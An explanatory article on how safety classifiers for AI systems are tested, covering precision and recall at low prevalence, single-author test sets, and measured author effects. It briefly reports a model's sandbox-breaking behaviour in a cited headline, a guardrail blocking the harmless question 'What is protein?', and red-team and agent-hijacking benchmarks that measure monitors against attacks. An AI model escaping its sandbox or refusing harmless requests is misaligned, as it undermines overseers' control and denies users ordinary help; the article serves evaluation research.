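# Building test sets for safety classifiers: single-author scenarios, independent validation and shadow deployment

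## What does a safety classifier's test score measure?

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail, is a model or a set of rules that labels a prompt, a response or an AI agent's action as harmful or harmless. It runs beside the AI system that does the user's work, and the operator blocks, reroutes or records whatever it flags. To evaluate a classifier, developers run it on a test set, a collection of items that are already labeled, and report how often its labels match the existing ones. That score depends not only on the classifier but also on who wrote the items and where they came from.

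### Where classifiers sit

The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the comparison in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes some of the models tested. The comparison distinguishes input guards from output guards. An input guard checks the prompt before the main model processes it. An output guard checks the main model's response, which matters when an innocent-looking request leads to a harmful answer. Some classifiers score the prompt and response in a single call. If the AI system is an agent that clicks, runs commands or calls other software, a classifier can also check each action before the agent carries it out.

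Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a current example. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and the restricted Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable's safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. Fable's classifiers block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains, and an older Claude model answers instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, Fable 5.1, describes a two-stage cybersecurity safeguard. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations, screens all traffic and escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity. The verdicts of the probe and a separate language model then determine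 whether to block the conversation.

Such systems flag some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes a June 2026 test in which the filter on the newly launched Fable 5 handed the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model. Users notice errors like this and complain, but usually nobody complains when a harmful request gets through.

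### The basic measures

Five quantities recur in what follows:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. (Some evaluators report specificity, which is one minus this rate.)
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.
- The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly.
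- Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is harmful.

Recall and precision can move in opposite directions. *OSGuard* (2026), *OSGuard* (2026)

On a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, DeAction, a guardrail from earlier work, had a precision of 0.82 on unsafe actions but a recall of only 0.21. It was usually right when it raised an alarm, but it missed about four in five unsafe actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to act as a guardrail, had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.48. Evaluators often combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which was 0.33 for DeAction and 0.59 for Claude.

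A classifier's flag rate includes correct blocks as well as false positives. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions. That figure also counts sessions rather than exchanges, and a session may contain many exchanges that could each trigger the safeguards. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's early finding that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% less often than Fable 5.1. That drop could come from fewer false positives or from lower recall. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but that claim needs separate evidence.

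The false positive rate also depends on what the developer means to block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) counts a block on professional virology as correct because the work is dual-use, meaning it could serve good or harmful ends. A virologist with a legitimate project would call the same block a mistake.

Most classifiers give each item a score and flag items that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both the false positive rate and recall, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. AUC (area under the curve) avoids the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for a classifier that guesses and 1 for one that ranks every harmful item above every harmless one. But AUC pools all possible thresholds, including many that no operator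 would accept, so two classifiers with the same AUC can have very different recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### The same classifier at two prevalences

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. A developer tests it on a set that is half harmful and half harmless, then runs it on a million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Balanced test set | Traffic |
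|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless items | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Harmful items flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless items flagged | 10 | 9,990 |
| Flag rate | 48% | 1.1% |
| Precision | 99% | 8.7% |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.16 |

The classifier makes errors at the same rates in both columns. Only the number of harmless items has changed, and with it precision falls from about 99% to about 8.7%, so that more than nine flags in ten are false alarms. In general, with prevalence $\pi$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$,

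$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f},$$

where the denominator is the flag rate. When $\pi$ is small, $f$ dominates. To make even half of its flags correct on this traffic, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.095%, a tenth of what it has. Plain accuracy, the share of all items that get the right label, is no help here: a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99.9% on the million exchanges.

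This arithmetic matters when developers pick a threshold. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) evaluates its classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records and selects the threshold by the Youden index, which maximises recall plus specificity. That rule gives equal weight to a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of false positive rate. In the traffic above, one point of recall is 10 harmful exchanges, while one point of false positive rate is 9,990 harmless ones. A set of 100 harmless records is also too small to show whether a false positive rate is 1% or 0.1%, since a single error amounts to 1%.

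In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for several of their classifiers so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They then compared how well the classifiers withstood attack. Using the same flag rate makes the comparison fair, at least for traffic that resembles WildChat.

### A score belongs to a population

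A safety classifier's test score estimates what share of the harmful prompts people will send the classifier would flag, based on the share it flags in a test set. If the test prompts are a random sample of the harmful prompts people will send, the only error is sampling error, which adding more prompts reduces. Otherwise, adding more prompts brings the score closer to the share the classifier would flag in some other population of prompts. The choice of test set determines that population, even if nobody made the choice deliberately.

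A classifier's score can vary widely between test sets. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) ran Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, at one fixed setting on two test sets. It flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of the hostile instructions in AgentDojo, a test for agents that use software tools. The false positive rates were nearly equal, at 9% and 10%, so a stricter setting does not explain the gap. The paper's explanation is that a classifier built to detect harmful content is only partly effective at detecting agents that break their operator's rules.

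Changing the test set can also reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify text under a policy the user supplies, compares the larger model with the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking. The safeguard model led by 46.3% to 43.2% on OpenAI's internal set and by an F1 of 82.9% to 79.8% on a moderation set from 2022. It trailed by 79.3% to 81.0% on ToxicChat, which consists of real users' prompts to an open-source chatbot. Scoring on the internal set is stricter, because an item counts as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every one of several policies. OpenAI also varied the policy text between sets, so the items may not account for the whole reversal.

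### Where test items come from

Developers often write test items themselves. They know their policy, so they can cover every category in it, including harms that no user has yet attempted, and they can write harmless items that closely resemble violations. XSTest, a widely used set that researchers wrote by hand, has 250 safe prompts containing alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4% on safe prompts of this sort, one of which asks how not to "bomb" a test at school. Few ordinary prompts are so misleading, so this rate does not show how much ordinary harmless traffic a classifier would block. Self-written items also leave out anything the developer failed to think of. If the same person also shaped the training data, the score may include an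 author effect, a part that depends on who wrote the items.

Hired writers bring more varied vocabulary and more ideas about what misuse looks like, but they still work from a brief and imagine a purpose they do not have. A writer paid to invent a fraudster's request may state the fraud more plainly than a real fraudster would.

A language model can write thousands of test items in any category or language for very little money, but the number of items can overstate their variety. In one test of how Claude itself handles influence operations, with the production classifiers switched off, Anthropic generated ten conversations from each of sixteen scenarios, so the 160 conversations rest on only sixteen ideas. When a classifier is trained on synthetic data, as Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers were, synthetic test items may also resemble the training data more closely than real users'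 messages do.

Red-teamers try to defeat a safeguard on the developer's behalf. Their transcripts represent determined misuse better than any brief can. But nearly every item is an attack, so the transcripts contain no information about how common misuse is and almost none about false positives. They also record what worked or failed against one system at one time. Cunningham and colleagues kept about 7,000 such exchanges as a fixed test set, all from red-teamers whose work had never entered the classifiers' training data.

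Only real users supply ordinary traffic, with its typos, half-finished thoughts and true proportion of harm. But a sample of that traffic represents only one product over one period. ToxicChat came from a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna. According to Artificial Analysis, roughly 7% of ToxicChat's test prompts are toxic, but the share may differ for a coding assistant or a hospital's help desk. The most serious harms are so rare that a random sample may contain none. Real traffic is also unlabeled, so someone has to decide which items were harmful.

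Many test sets mix these origins. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a commercial guardrail whose developers drew test items from production traffic and had their defensive team add some benign cases where production yielded too few. Adding cases is a sensible way to measure false positives, but precision on the resulting set no longer estimates precision in production. Averages across public sets have a similar problem. Artificial Analysis averages F1 scores from ToxicChat, XSTest and WildGuardTest, which together contain both synthetic and human-written items. It weights the three scores equally so that the much larger ToxicChat does not dominate. The average is a reasonable way to rank classifiers, but it does not correspond to the traffic of any actual product, since about 44% of XSTest is unsafe compared with 7% of ToxicChat, and F1 changes with the share of unsafe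 items.

### Known cases, adversaries and ordinary traffic

A test of a safety classifier may measure how it performs on known kinds of cases, against an adversary, or on ordinary traffic. Anthropic reports on all three for Fable 5.1, using different data for each.

A fixed set of labelled examples is enough to test a classifier on known kinds of case, and recall by category is the natural measure. Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" Anthropic's set of harmful cybersecurity examples. A saturated set can no longer distinguish a good classifier from a better one, but it can still reveal regressions, since a later version that misses items in the set has clearly got worse.

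A fixed test set cannot simulate an adversary who tries something else after being blocked. Red-teaming results instead consist of the effort spent and the failures found. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without obtaining a complete working exploit from that model alone. Cunningham and colleagues report one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on their final system, or 0.005 per thousand. That rate depends on the red-teamers' skill and potential earnings, so multiplying it by the volume of live traffic would not reliably predict how many attacks will succeed.

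On ordinary traffic, the main concerns are how often the classifier interferes with harmless work and how much rare harm it misses. Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions from real use of earlier models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. It found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5. Cunningham and colleagues used shadow deployment, in which a classifier runs on live traffic while the operator records its verdicts without acting on them. Over a month, their final system flagged 0.05% of queries, so its false positive rate on that traffic was at most about 0.05%, even if every flag was wrong. Recall can't be estimated from these flags alone, because any harmful exchanges the classifier missed are among the unflagged 99.95%.

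## How can a single author make a classifier look better than it is?

When developers write their own test items, one person often writes all of them. Each item, or scenario, represents a harmful or harmless use of the AI system. A set is single-author if all its scenarios come from one person, or from one model given one prompt, since models have writing habits too. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), a study of how agents handle conflicting instructions, came close to the second case with 1,080 scenarios that Claude Opus 5 wrote from a single guide.

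Suppose an engineer at a bank builds a classifier to stop people from using the bank's chat assistant for fraud. To test it, she writes 300 harmful scenarios and 300 harmless ones. The classifier flags 285 of the harmful ones, a recall of 95%. Her authorship could make that figure misleading in at least five ways.

### Giveaway wording, length or format

The engineer finds fraud more interesting to write about than opening hours, and it shows:

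- Harmful: "I want to send customers a text that looks like it comes from the bank, so that they reply with their passwords. Please write it."
- Harmless: "When does the branch open?"

If the other scenarios follow the same pattern, a rule that flags every prompt of more than 15 words will score almost perfectly without detecting fraud. A classifier trained on such data can learn the same rule, and nobody will notice until it flags a customer's long but legitimate message about a lost card.

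Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, looked for rules this crude in public test data for AI agents. In a sample from LinuxArena, a test environment for agents that work on live software systems, attacks tended to use shorter commands. Average command length alone separated 176 attacks from 400 honest runs with an AUC of 0.910. For data from AgentDojo, they built a lookup table that recorded only whether the calls to each software tool were mostly safe or mostly unsafe. The table reached an F1 of 0.901, but this fell to 0.495 on a subject area it had not covered, because few tools appear in more than one area. Neither data set is the work of a single author, so giveaways can appear without one, but a single author has no colleagues whose habits would dilute their own.

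A classifier doesn't necessarily rely on a giveaway in the data. Among LinuxArena runs with commands of similar length, an existing monitor still separated attacks from honest runs well (AUC 0.896), so its scores depended on more than length. To test reliance directly, Demirkiran and Ernstberger edited 64 agent steps and asked models to judge each version. Replacing the tools' names with meaningless codes made Claude Haiku 4.5 block 11.5 percentage points more often and cut its accuracy from 73% to 62%. Rewording a tag that marks outside content made it block 8.3 points less often and raised its accuracy to 82%. Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so the edits changed only its false positives. The same edits changed GPT-5.6 Luna's results by about one point at most.

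Haiku and Luna are general-purpose models that the researchers prompted to act as guards. Their results suggest that giveaways can also distort the score of an off-the-shelf classifier that never saw the author's data, but only if the classifier already responds to the giveaway. Alarming vocabulary is probably one such giveaway. *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of agents hijacked by hostile instructions, checks each run for 26 suspicious terms. At least one appears in 71.0% of attacked runs, 23.9% of ordinary harmless runs and 97.3% of "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that look suspicious. A detector that flagged any run containing one of these terms would therefore have a recall of 71% and a false positive rate of 24% or 97%, depending on which harmless runs the author included.

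Authors can remove the giveaways they think of. Laddha and colleagues ran an automatic check for wording that gave an option away. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) gives every conversation eight user turns, so a classifier using only length would score at chance. But the harmful and harmless conversations come from different families of templates, so a classifier could still learn to recognise the templates.

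### The same writer in training and test

The engineer also wrote the scenarios that trained her classifier. Both of these are harmful:

- Training: "Hypothetically, how would someone open an account in another person's name?"
- Test: "Hypothetically, how would someone cash a cheque made out to another person?"

The classifier may flag the second because it has learned that "Hypothetically, how would someone" precedes a request for fraud. This engineer imagines fraudsters talking that way, but an actual customer with the same aim might write "cheque isnt in my name but need the cash today". Randomly splitting her scenarios into training and test sets does not help, because her habits end up in both sets.

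Social scientists face the same problem, since they often classify many texts from each of a few people. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, warns that a classifier can learn the "ungeneralizable idiosyncrasies" of individuals and then do worse on new people. The usual remedy is to keep all of one person's texts in either the training set or the test set. Anglin allows an exception for a classifier that will only process texts by people already in the data. That exception doesn't cover a safety classifier for the public, which has to work on texts by new people.

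Model-written data raises the same difficulty at a larger scale. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a guardrail for AI agents, used one four-stage pipeline to produce both the training data and two test sets, the larger of which has 63,431 items. It used separate prompt templates and risk descriptions for the test items and added five models to the two that checked the labels. Separate templates stop the classifier from scoring well by recognising a template, but they may not remove phrasing that the generating models use with every template.

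An off-the-shelf classifier gets no such help unless the model that wrote its training data also wrote the test. When the engineer compares her classifier with a commercial one on her own scenarios, part of any lead may come from her classifier being fitted to her writing. That part will disappear when customers do the writing.

### One person's policy, scenarios and labels

Before she wrote any scenarios, the engineer wrote the policy that defines fraud. She was thinking of strangers:

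- Labelled harmful: "Write an invoice for work I never did, addressed to a company I found online."
- Labelled harmless: "Write a letter from my mother asking her bank to move her savings to my account."

Someone who had worked on financial abuse of the elderly would at least question the second label. The engineer's classifier lets the request through, which matches her label, so the result counts as a success. More often, she would not think of such a request, and the test set would contain nothing like it. Her test can't reveal mistakes in her own idea of fraud, because it only shows where the classifier departs from that idea.

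An author who also sets the criteria risks "a benchmark that cannot fail", as Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues (2026) warn in *AspisAI*. They tested a rule-based checker of whether organisations comply with security standards, rather than a safety classifier. One author wrote the rules, the evidence and the expected answers, and the checker gave the expected answer in all 11 cases. They take this as evidence that the checker works as designed, not that it will work elsewhere. The checker also found all three gaps in the evidence, but the author had put them there, so the result does not show that it would find a gap nobody had thought of. When the team deliberately tried to break the checker, they found two defects that the main test had missed, one of which was that it accepts evidence that an organisation merely declares. The team also compared seven of the system's links between standards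 with references published by NIST, the US standards agency. Four matched exactly, and the other three pointed to related requirements. The difference between this result and the 11 out of 11 does not measure the effect of having a single author, because the 11 cases tested decisions and the comparison tested links.

Asking an AI assistant to write the tests may not provide a second author. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), a study of software testing by one person, acknowledges that the same language model helped write both the code and the tests for its central result. The study treats the model as an author shared by the code and the tests, in addition to their single human author.

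Psychologists use the term criterion contamination when the standard for judging a test depends on the same thing as the test itself. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) adapts the idea to guardrails. In its definition, a detector scores a surface feature of a text, and the evaluator labels the texts by a proxy that correlates with that feature but sometimes disagrees with the harm the evaluator cares about. Xiao proves that under these conditions, even a perfect AUC against the proxy guarantees nothing about how well the detector identifies the harm.

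The proof is short. Let the detector's scores be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the proxy label call an item harmful whenever its score exceeds ½. The AUC against the proxy is then 1. Now suppose that the true label agrees with the proxy for a random fraction $a$ of items and is the opposite for the rest. A truly harmful item scores in the upper half with probability $a$, and a truly harmless one with probability $1-a$. The harmful item outranks the harmless one whenever it is in the upper half and the other is in the lower half, which has probability $a^2$. If both are in the same half, which has probability $2a(1-a)$, it outranks the other half the time. So

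$$\text{AUC} = a^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2a(1-a) = a.$$

A detector with a perfect AUC on the proxy label can have any AUC on the true label, down to zero in the worst case. If the evaluator has evidence that the proxy and the true label produce similar score distributions, the two AUCs must be close.

Xiao also examined DonkeyRail, a public guardrail that flags an agent's reply if it closely resembles stored records. DonkeyRail has an AUC of 0.998 on its original test set, where every positive example contains one fixed phrase and no negative example does. Xiao then defined a reply as harmful if it caused two later agents to carry out an unwanted instruction. Under that definition, DonkeyRail had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than chance, at separating harmful replies from legitimate ones, many of which reused text at the user's request. The two sets contain different texts, so Xiao does not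 attribute the whole drop to the change in labels.

An off-the-shelf classifier was not built around the engineer's policy, so her labels can lower its score. If it flagged the letter from the mother, her test would record a false positive. But the test omits the harms she failed to imagine, whichever classifier she runs on it, so any classifier that would have missed them looks better than it is.

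### No ambiguous middle

An author who wants clean labels tends to write scenarios that nobody could argue about:

- Harmful: "Help me steal a customer's savings."
- Harmless: "How do I order a new debit card?"

Customers also ask things like "How do banks decide that a transfer looks suspicious?" The person asking may be a student, a money launderer or someone whose rent payment the bank has just stopped. An author working alone may leave out such requests because they are hard to label, but a classifier is also most likely to get them wrong. Suppose it catches 99% of blatant harmful requests and 60% of ambiguous ones. Its recall is 99% on a test set of only blatant requests, but about 80% on traffic where half of the harmful requests are ambiguous. Leaving out the ambiguous requests raises the score even if the classifier was never trained on the author's data, so an off-the-shelf classifier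 benefits as much as her own.

XSTest covers part of the gap with safe prompts that contain alarming words. But a person could easily label the example that *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) cites, which asks how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program). Test sets also need separate scenarios for harmful requests in bland language. In *AgentDrift*, 20.4% of attacked runs contain no suspicious keyword, outside recipient or outside link, so a reader can recognise the attack only by comparing the agent's actions with its task.

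### Variants that count as separate items

To reach 300 harmful scenarios, the engineer takes a few ideas and changes the details:

- "Write a text that pretends to come from a bank and asks for the customer's password."
- "Write a text that pretends to come from a building society and asks for the customer's PIN."

A classifier that flags one of these will probably flag the other, so the second adds little information. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics, the design effect. With $m$ items per template and a correlation of $\rho$ between results within a template, it is

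$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

and dividing the number of items by it gives the effective sample size. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 300 scenarios carry about as much information as 88 independent ones. If the classifier always treats variants alike, the correlation is 1 and the 300 scenarios are worth 12. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which make the same kind of adjustment from the observed results. The loss of information is the same whether or not the classifier has seen the author's data.

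Unequal numbers of variants also change what an average measures. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found an example in agent steps from AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests to agents, where harmful interactions contributed 7.3 steps each on average and harmless ones 1.7. TS-Guard, a classifier for agents' actions, had an F1 of 0.902 when each step counted once and 0.719 when each interaction counted once. F1 fell along with the harmful share, which went from 72% to 37%. Balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and specificity, rose slightly from 0.754 to 0.776, so TS-Guard was no worse at telling harmful from harmless. When each step counted once, a rule that called everything unsafe would have had an F1 of 0.836.

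Thresholds can also fit templates too closely. For each of two models, Xiao raised DonkeyRail's threshold until it flagged none of 192 legitimate replies. With new request templates and source records in new formats, DonkeyRail flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other at those thresholds.

### Bias and uncertainty

Giveaways, shared authorship of training and test items, shared blind spots and missing ambiguous cases all cause bias, meaning they shift the score the test would give on average, however many scenarios the author writes. Template variants mainly cause uncertainty. They leave that average roughly unchanged but make the score from any one test less reliable than it would be with the same number of unrelated items. They also cause bias if variants of one template end up in both training and test data.

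Relying on one author adds uncertainty even if she had nothing to do with the classifier and writes excellent scenarios. The classifier may simply be better or worse at her style and choice of subjects than at other people's. Suppose that recall varies from author to author around a mean $p$ with standard deviation $\tau$. If $A$ authors write $n$ harmful scenarios between them in equal shares, the variance of the measured recall is roughly

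$$\frac{\tau^2}{A} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

The usual formula for a confidence interval includes only the second term. For the engineer's result, with $p = 0.95$ and $n = 300$, it gives a standard error of 1.26 percentage points and a 95% interval of about ±2.5 points. If $\tau$ is 0.10 and there is one author, the first term is 0.01, more than sixty times the second, and the interval grows to about ±20 points.

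| | 300 harmful scenarios | 3,000 harmful scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula, ignoring authors | ±2.5 points | ±0.8 points |
| 1 author | ±19.8 | ±19.6 |
| 10 authors | ±6.7 | ±6.2 |
| 30 authors | ±4.3 | ±3.7 |

Writing ten times as many scenarios would narrow the engineer's interval by 0.2 points, while splitting the original 300 with nine other people would narrow it by 13. On these assumptions, her 300 scenarios give about as precise an estimate as five scenarios, each written by a different person. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* applies the same reasoning to its own data. Its author chose not to add more software modules because the main limit was having one author and one codebase.

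The intervals are approximate. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so ±20 points around 95% means that recall could be much lower but only a little higher. The value of $\tau$ is also an assumption. In a simulation, Anglin uses 0.1 for the variation between people, but as a plausible setting rather than a measurement. The few measurements of author effects come from other kinds of text classification.

The engineer also cannot estimate $\tau$ from her own set, because measuring variation between authors requires at least two of them. In Anglin's method, the degrees of freedom are the number of authors minus one, so she has none. Correcting for a small number of authors matters even when there are several. In Anglin's simulation with 20 people and about 30 texts each, nominal 95% intervals that allowed for clustering but not for the small number of people contained the true value 93.0% of the time.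 Allowing for both raised this to 94.7%.

The formula also treats the author as a random choice from all the people who might have written the test, but the engineer is not one, because her classifier learned from her own scenarios. Her interval should therefore be as wide as the one in the table, and its centre is probably too high.

### Authors who write hard scenarios

A self-written test can also make a classifier look worse than it is. In *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications*, Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail that checks automatically drafted business emails for personal data and policy breaches. The guardrail uses pattern matching rather than a language model. On 29 hand-written drafts, it caught 11 of 16 violations (a recall of 0.688) and blocked 4 of 13 clean drafts (a false positive rate of 0.308). Its precision was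 0.733.

The set included at least ten clear violations and eight plainly clean drafts. The team wrote the rest to defeat the guardrail's published list of patterns. Every violation the guardrail missed was worded or formatted in a way the list did not cover. Every clean draft it blocked contained a harmless number that resembled a sensitive one, such as a 16-digit order reference that looked like a card number.

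Grynets and colleagues do not treat these figures as error rates for real email. They write that the figures describe "the shape of the two failure modes, not their frequency", and that measuring the frequency would require a representative sample of traffic. They also do not combine precision and recall into one score, because a false alarm only takes some of a reviewer's time, while an email with a missed violation gets sent. The set is also too small to give precise rates. A standard 95% interval for 11 out of 16 is about 44% to 86%.

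The reported recall depends heavily on how many difficult drafts the team decided to write. If all five misses were among the six difficult violations, as the team's description suggests, the guardrail caught every clear violation and one of the six difficult ones. At those rates, its recall would be about 96% rather than 69% on email where 95% of violations are clear. But the team consulted the pattern list when writing the difficult drafts, so the drafts tested weaknesses the team already suspected. They do not show how the guardrail would handle a kind of violation the team had not thought of. A self-written set can therefore be harder than real traffic in some respects and easier in others, and the team cannot tell from the score alone which effect is larger.

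### What single-author sets are good for

A single-author set works well as a regression test between an old version of a classifier and a new one. Both versions are tested on the same author's scenarios, so much of the author effect cancels out. Suppose the engineer's old version flags 285 of her 300 harmful scenarios and the new one flags 270, missing 18 that the old one caught and catching 3 that it missed. The classifier's recall on customers' messages may be neither 95% nor 90%, but she has good reason to investigate the drop before she releases the new version. The comparison is less fair if she trained the new version on more of her own writing, because it might then have improved only on her style. Grynets and colleagues' design includes a check of this kind, which scores each new version on a labelled set and holds back deployment if quality has fallen. Their pattern-matching guardrail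 always gives the same answer for the same draft, so any change in its score on the 29 drafts must come from a change to the guardrail or the drafts.

Single-author sets can also show whether each rule in a policy works at all. One scenario per rule may be enough to expose a rule that never fires. If the classifier gets a correctly labelled scenario wrong, that is a real defect, whoever wrote the scenario. The bank can fix it without knowing how often customers will run into it.

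## How large are author effects where they have been measured?

To get the interval of ±20 points, the engineer assumed that recall varies between authors with a standard deviation τ of 0.10. Two studies from 2019 measured author effects directly. Their models are long obsolete and neither study tested a guardrail, but both recorded who wrote each item, which few later studies have done.

### Crowdworkers who wrote the questions

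Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, used three data sets that record who wrote each example. Crowdworkers wrote multiple-choice questions about science for OpenBookQA and about everyday knowledge for CommonsenseQA. For MNLI, they read one sentence and wrote a second that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. A few people wrote most of each set, and a single person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. Geva and colleagues trained BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on each set.

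They first attached the author's ID to every item.

| | Authors | Items | Accuracy without ID | Accuracy with ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 5,457 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 11,096 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 380 | 402,517 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

An ID contains no information about science, so a gain means the author's habits help to predict the answer. The gain on CommonsenseQA could easily be chance (p = 0.12), but the gains on OpenBookQA (p = 0.018) and MNLI (p far smaller) probably are not.

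A model in ordinary use isn't given author IDs, but it may be able to infer the author from the text. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to recognise the five most productive authors in each dataset. Its F1 scores were 0.76 to 0.91 on CommonsenseQA and 0.8 for OpenBookQA's top author, but below 0.5 on MNLI.

They then tested BERT on authors it had never seen, and compared its accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. In OpenBookQA, they held out five groups of five minor authors, and accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points in every group. The 23-point fall comes from only about 44 questions (0.8% of the data) and had a standard deviation of 7.8 points across runs. Accuracy fell for two of the five groups in CommonsenseQA and three of the five in MNLI. When the test items all came from one prolific author, accuracy fell in 7 cases out of 15 and rose in the other 8.

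Some authors write harder questions than others. To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of a prolific author's test items into the training data, and removed other items to keep the training set's size constant. If the author's questions were just hard, a few examples should not help much. Accuracy on the remaining items rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but hardly changed in MNLI, which suggests that MNLI's authors differed mostly in how hard their items were.

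This result is the most relevant to the engineer, who wrote both her training and test scenarios. But the extra examples could have taught BERT an author's favourite subjects as well as their style. Geva and colleagues also ran the check only for single authors, so harder questions may explain part of the 12-to-23-point drops for the groups.

The single-author results also give a rough check on τ. Across the five authors in each set, the published differences have a standard deviation of about 8 points in OpenBookQA, 5 in CommonsenseQA and 3 in MNLI. Their average is within 2 points of zero in all three, so testing on one unseen, prolific author made the score less predictable but did not lower it on average. If a safety classifier's recall varied this much, the engineer's interval would be between ±7 and ±17 points, which is narrower than ±20 but much wider than the ±2.5 from the usual formula.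 However, these results measure accuracy on multiple-choice questions rather than recall, and five authors are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely.

### Two users who wrote most of the hate speech

*Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) covers a task much closer to a guardrail's. Its main data set is Waseem and Hovy's 2016 collection of tweets labelled as racist, sexist or neither. Arango and colleagues could still retrieve 14,949 of the tweets, and two users had written 65% of the hateful ones. They calculated that a rule that identified those two users and labelled everyone else's tweets harmless would have a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of 87%.

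Two published classifiers, from 2017 and 2018, had F1 scores above 90% on this data. Arango and colleagues reproduced the scores and found that both depended on information leaking from the test set into training. The 2017 classifier learned its word representations from the whole data set, including the test tweets. The developers of the 2018 classifier duplicated hateful tweets before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could end up in both the training and test sets. Arango and colleagues corrected both mistakes, which were unrelated to authorship, and in a separate experiment split the data so that no user appeared in both sets.

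| Macro F1 | 2017 classifier | 2018 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 93.1% | 94.5% |
| Leakage removed | 73.1% | 79.6% |
| No shared users | 43.9% | 34.9% |

Leakage therefore accounts for falls of 20 and 15 points. The further falls of 29 and 45 points are not purely an author effect, because the last test also had two classes instead of three and a higher share of hateful tweets, which affects F1. Its precision and recall figures imply that about 53% of the test tweets were hateful, compared with 32% of the whole set.

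Recall also fell sharply on unseen users. With leakage removed but the same users in the training and test sets, the 2017 classifier caught 64% of racist tweets and 48% of sexist ones. It caught 15% of hateful tweets by unseen users. The 2018 classifier caught 81% of racist tweets and 77% of sexist ones when users were shared, but 3.5% of hateful tweets by unseen users.

The subject matter changed along with the users. Klubička and Fernández (2018), in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, found that one user had written 1,927 of the 1,942 racist tweets they could retrieve, and that most of the racist tweets were about Islam. About 14% of the sexist tweets mentioned *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show. Arango and colleagues kept at least 85% of each class in the training data, so the two most prolific users can never have been in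 the test set. The classifiers learned hate largely from those two people and were tested on hate from others, who were often writing about something else. The experiment shows that a score can depend heavily on a handful of people, but not how much of that is due to their style.

Arango and colleagues also tried to fix the data by capping each user at 250 tweets per class. This left few hateful tweets, so they added more from a second data set. Macro F1 on unseen users was then 78% and 76%. But the added tweets were all hateful and made up nearly half of the hateful class, so any sign that a tweet came from the second data set would have revealed its label.

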